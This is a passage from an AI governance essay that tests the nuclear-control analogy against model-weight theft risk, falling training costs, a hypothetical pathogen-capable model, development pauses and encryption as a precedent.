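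A second nuclear bomb takes as much uranium and enrichment work as the first, and a thief who steals enough uranium for one bomb can't turn it into two. An AI developer pays for a training run only once, no matter how many copies of the model people make. Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on compute, accept that releasing model weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

Suppose 20 sites each have a 5 percent chance per year of losing what they guard. If each could lose one bomb's worth of uranium, the expected loss would be one bomb's worth a year, which would be terrible but limited. If each held a copy of the same model weights, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one site losing them in a given year would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, and a single thief could then give the model to everyone. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on losses above a certain quantity,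 but people guarding model weights must protect every copy.

Developers were far below that standard in 2024. Belfield cites a RAND scale with five levels of security for model weights and says that no company had reached level three, which should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out a capable state would require level four or five.

Even after a leak, chip controls can still limit how many copies a thief runs at once.

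### Dangerous today and cheap in three years

Vermeer presents his scenarios as different ways AI might develop, but falling costs could move a single capability from one scenario to another. Suppose a frontier model that took $100 million of compute to train can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. This fits his scenario in which AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets, and parts of the nuclear model may work. In three years, training a model with the same ability could cost between about $500,000 and $4 million. That fits his scenario in which AI is dangerous but newcomers can easily compete, where he warns that aggressive controls may be counterproductive.

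The change could come sooner than three years. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best hosted ones by about four to eight months, so a well-funded company might publish a model with the same ability long before a small group could afford to train one.

Rules based on compute don't solve this problem, and Belfield doesn't claim they do. He expects the threshold for regulation to rise over time so that it always covers just a few frontier systems, which means releasing older capabilities from control. He also says his proposals would be much less attractive if methods improved significantly or developers became better at spreading a training run across many sites.

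Vermeer suggests genetic engineering as a precedent for governing AI that is both dangerous and easy to make. Trusted bodies such as the US National Academies could help developers agree on norms, perhaps with an international organisation modelled on the World Health Organization. Norms worked for recombinant DNA when few people could do the experiments and most of them belonged to the same profession. In the first year of the pathogen example, the few developers with such a model could still follow norms, such as keeping the weights private. By the third year, people with no professional reputation to lose could also have the model.

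Another response is to stop the leading companies from training the model. Suppose they all wait a year, during which better methods cut the cost of training it from $100 million to $33 million. If the cost keeps falling at that rate, it will reach $3.7 million two years after the model first appears, the same date as without the pause. The public avoids a year of danger, but defenders have two years instead of three to study a working example before the cheap version arrives. This calculation somewhat understates the effect of a pause, because followers learn from the leaders' methods and outputs and would probably slow down too. It still suggests that a pause would delay the first version by more than the cheap one.

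The seriousness of the hard case depends on what else an attacker needs. If the danger is a pathogen, governments can still control laboratories and DNA suppliers, and if it is a cyber attack, defenders can use the interval to patch important systems.

Some capabilities may need only a computer and have no adequate defence by the time they become cheap. Encryption is the right precedent for these. A government that insisted on preventing people from having them would have to keep lowering its compute limit until it covered ordinary businesses and eventually private homes, which is further than the United States ever went with encryption.
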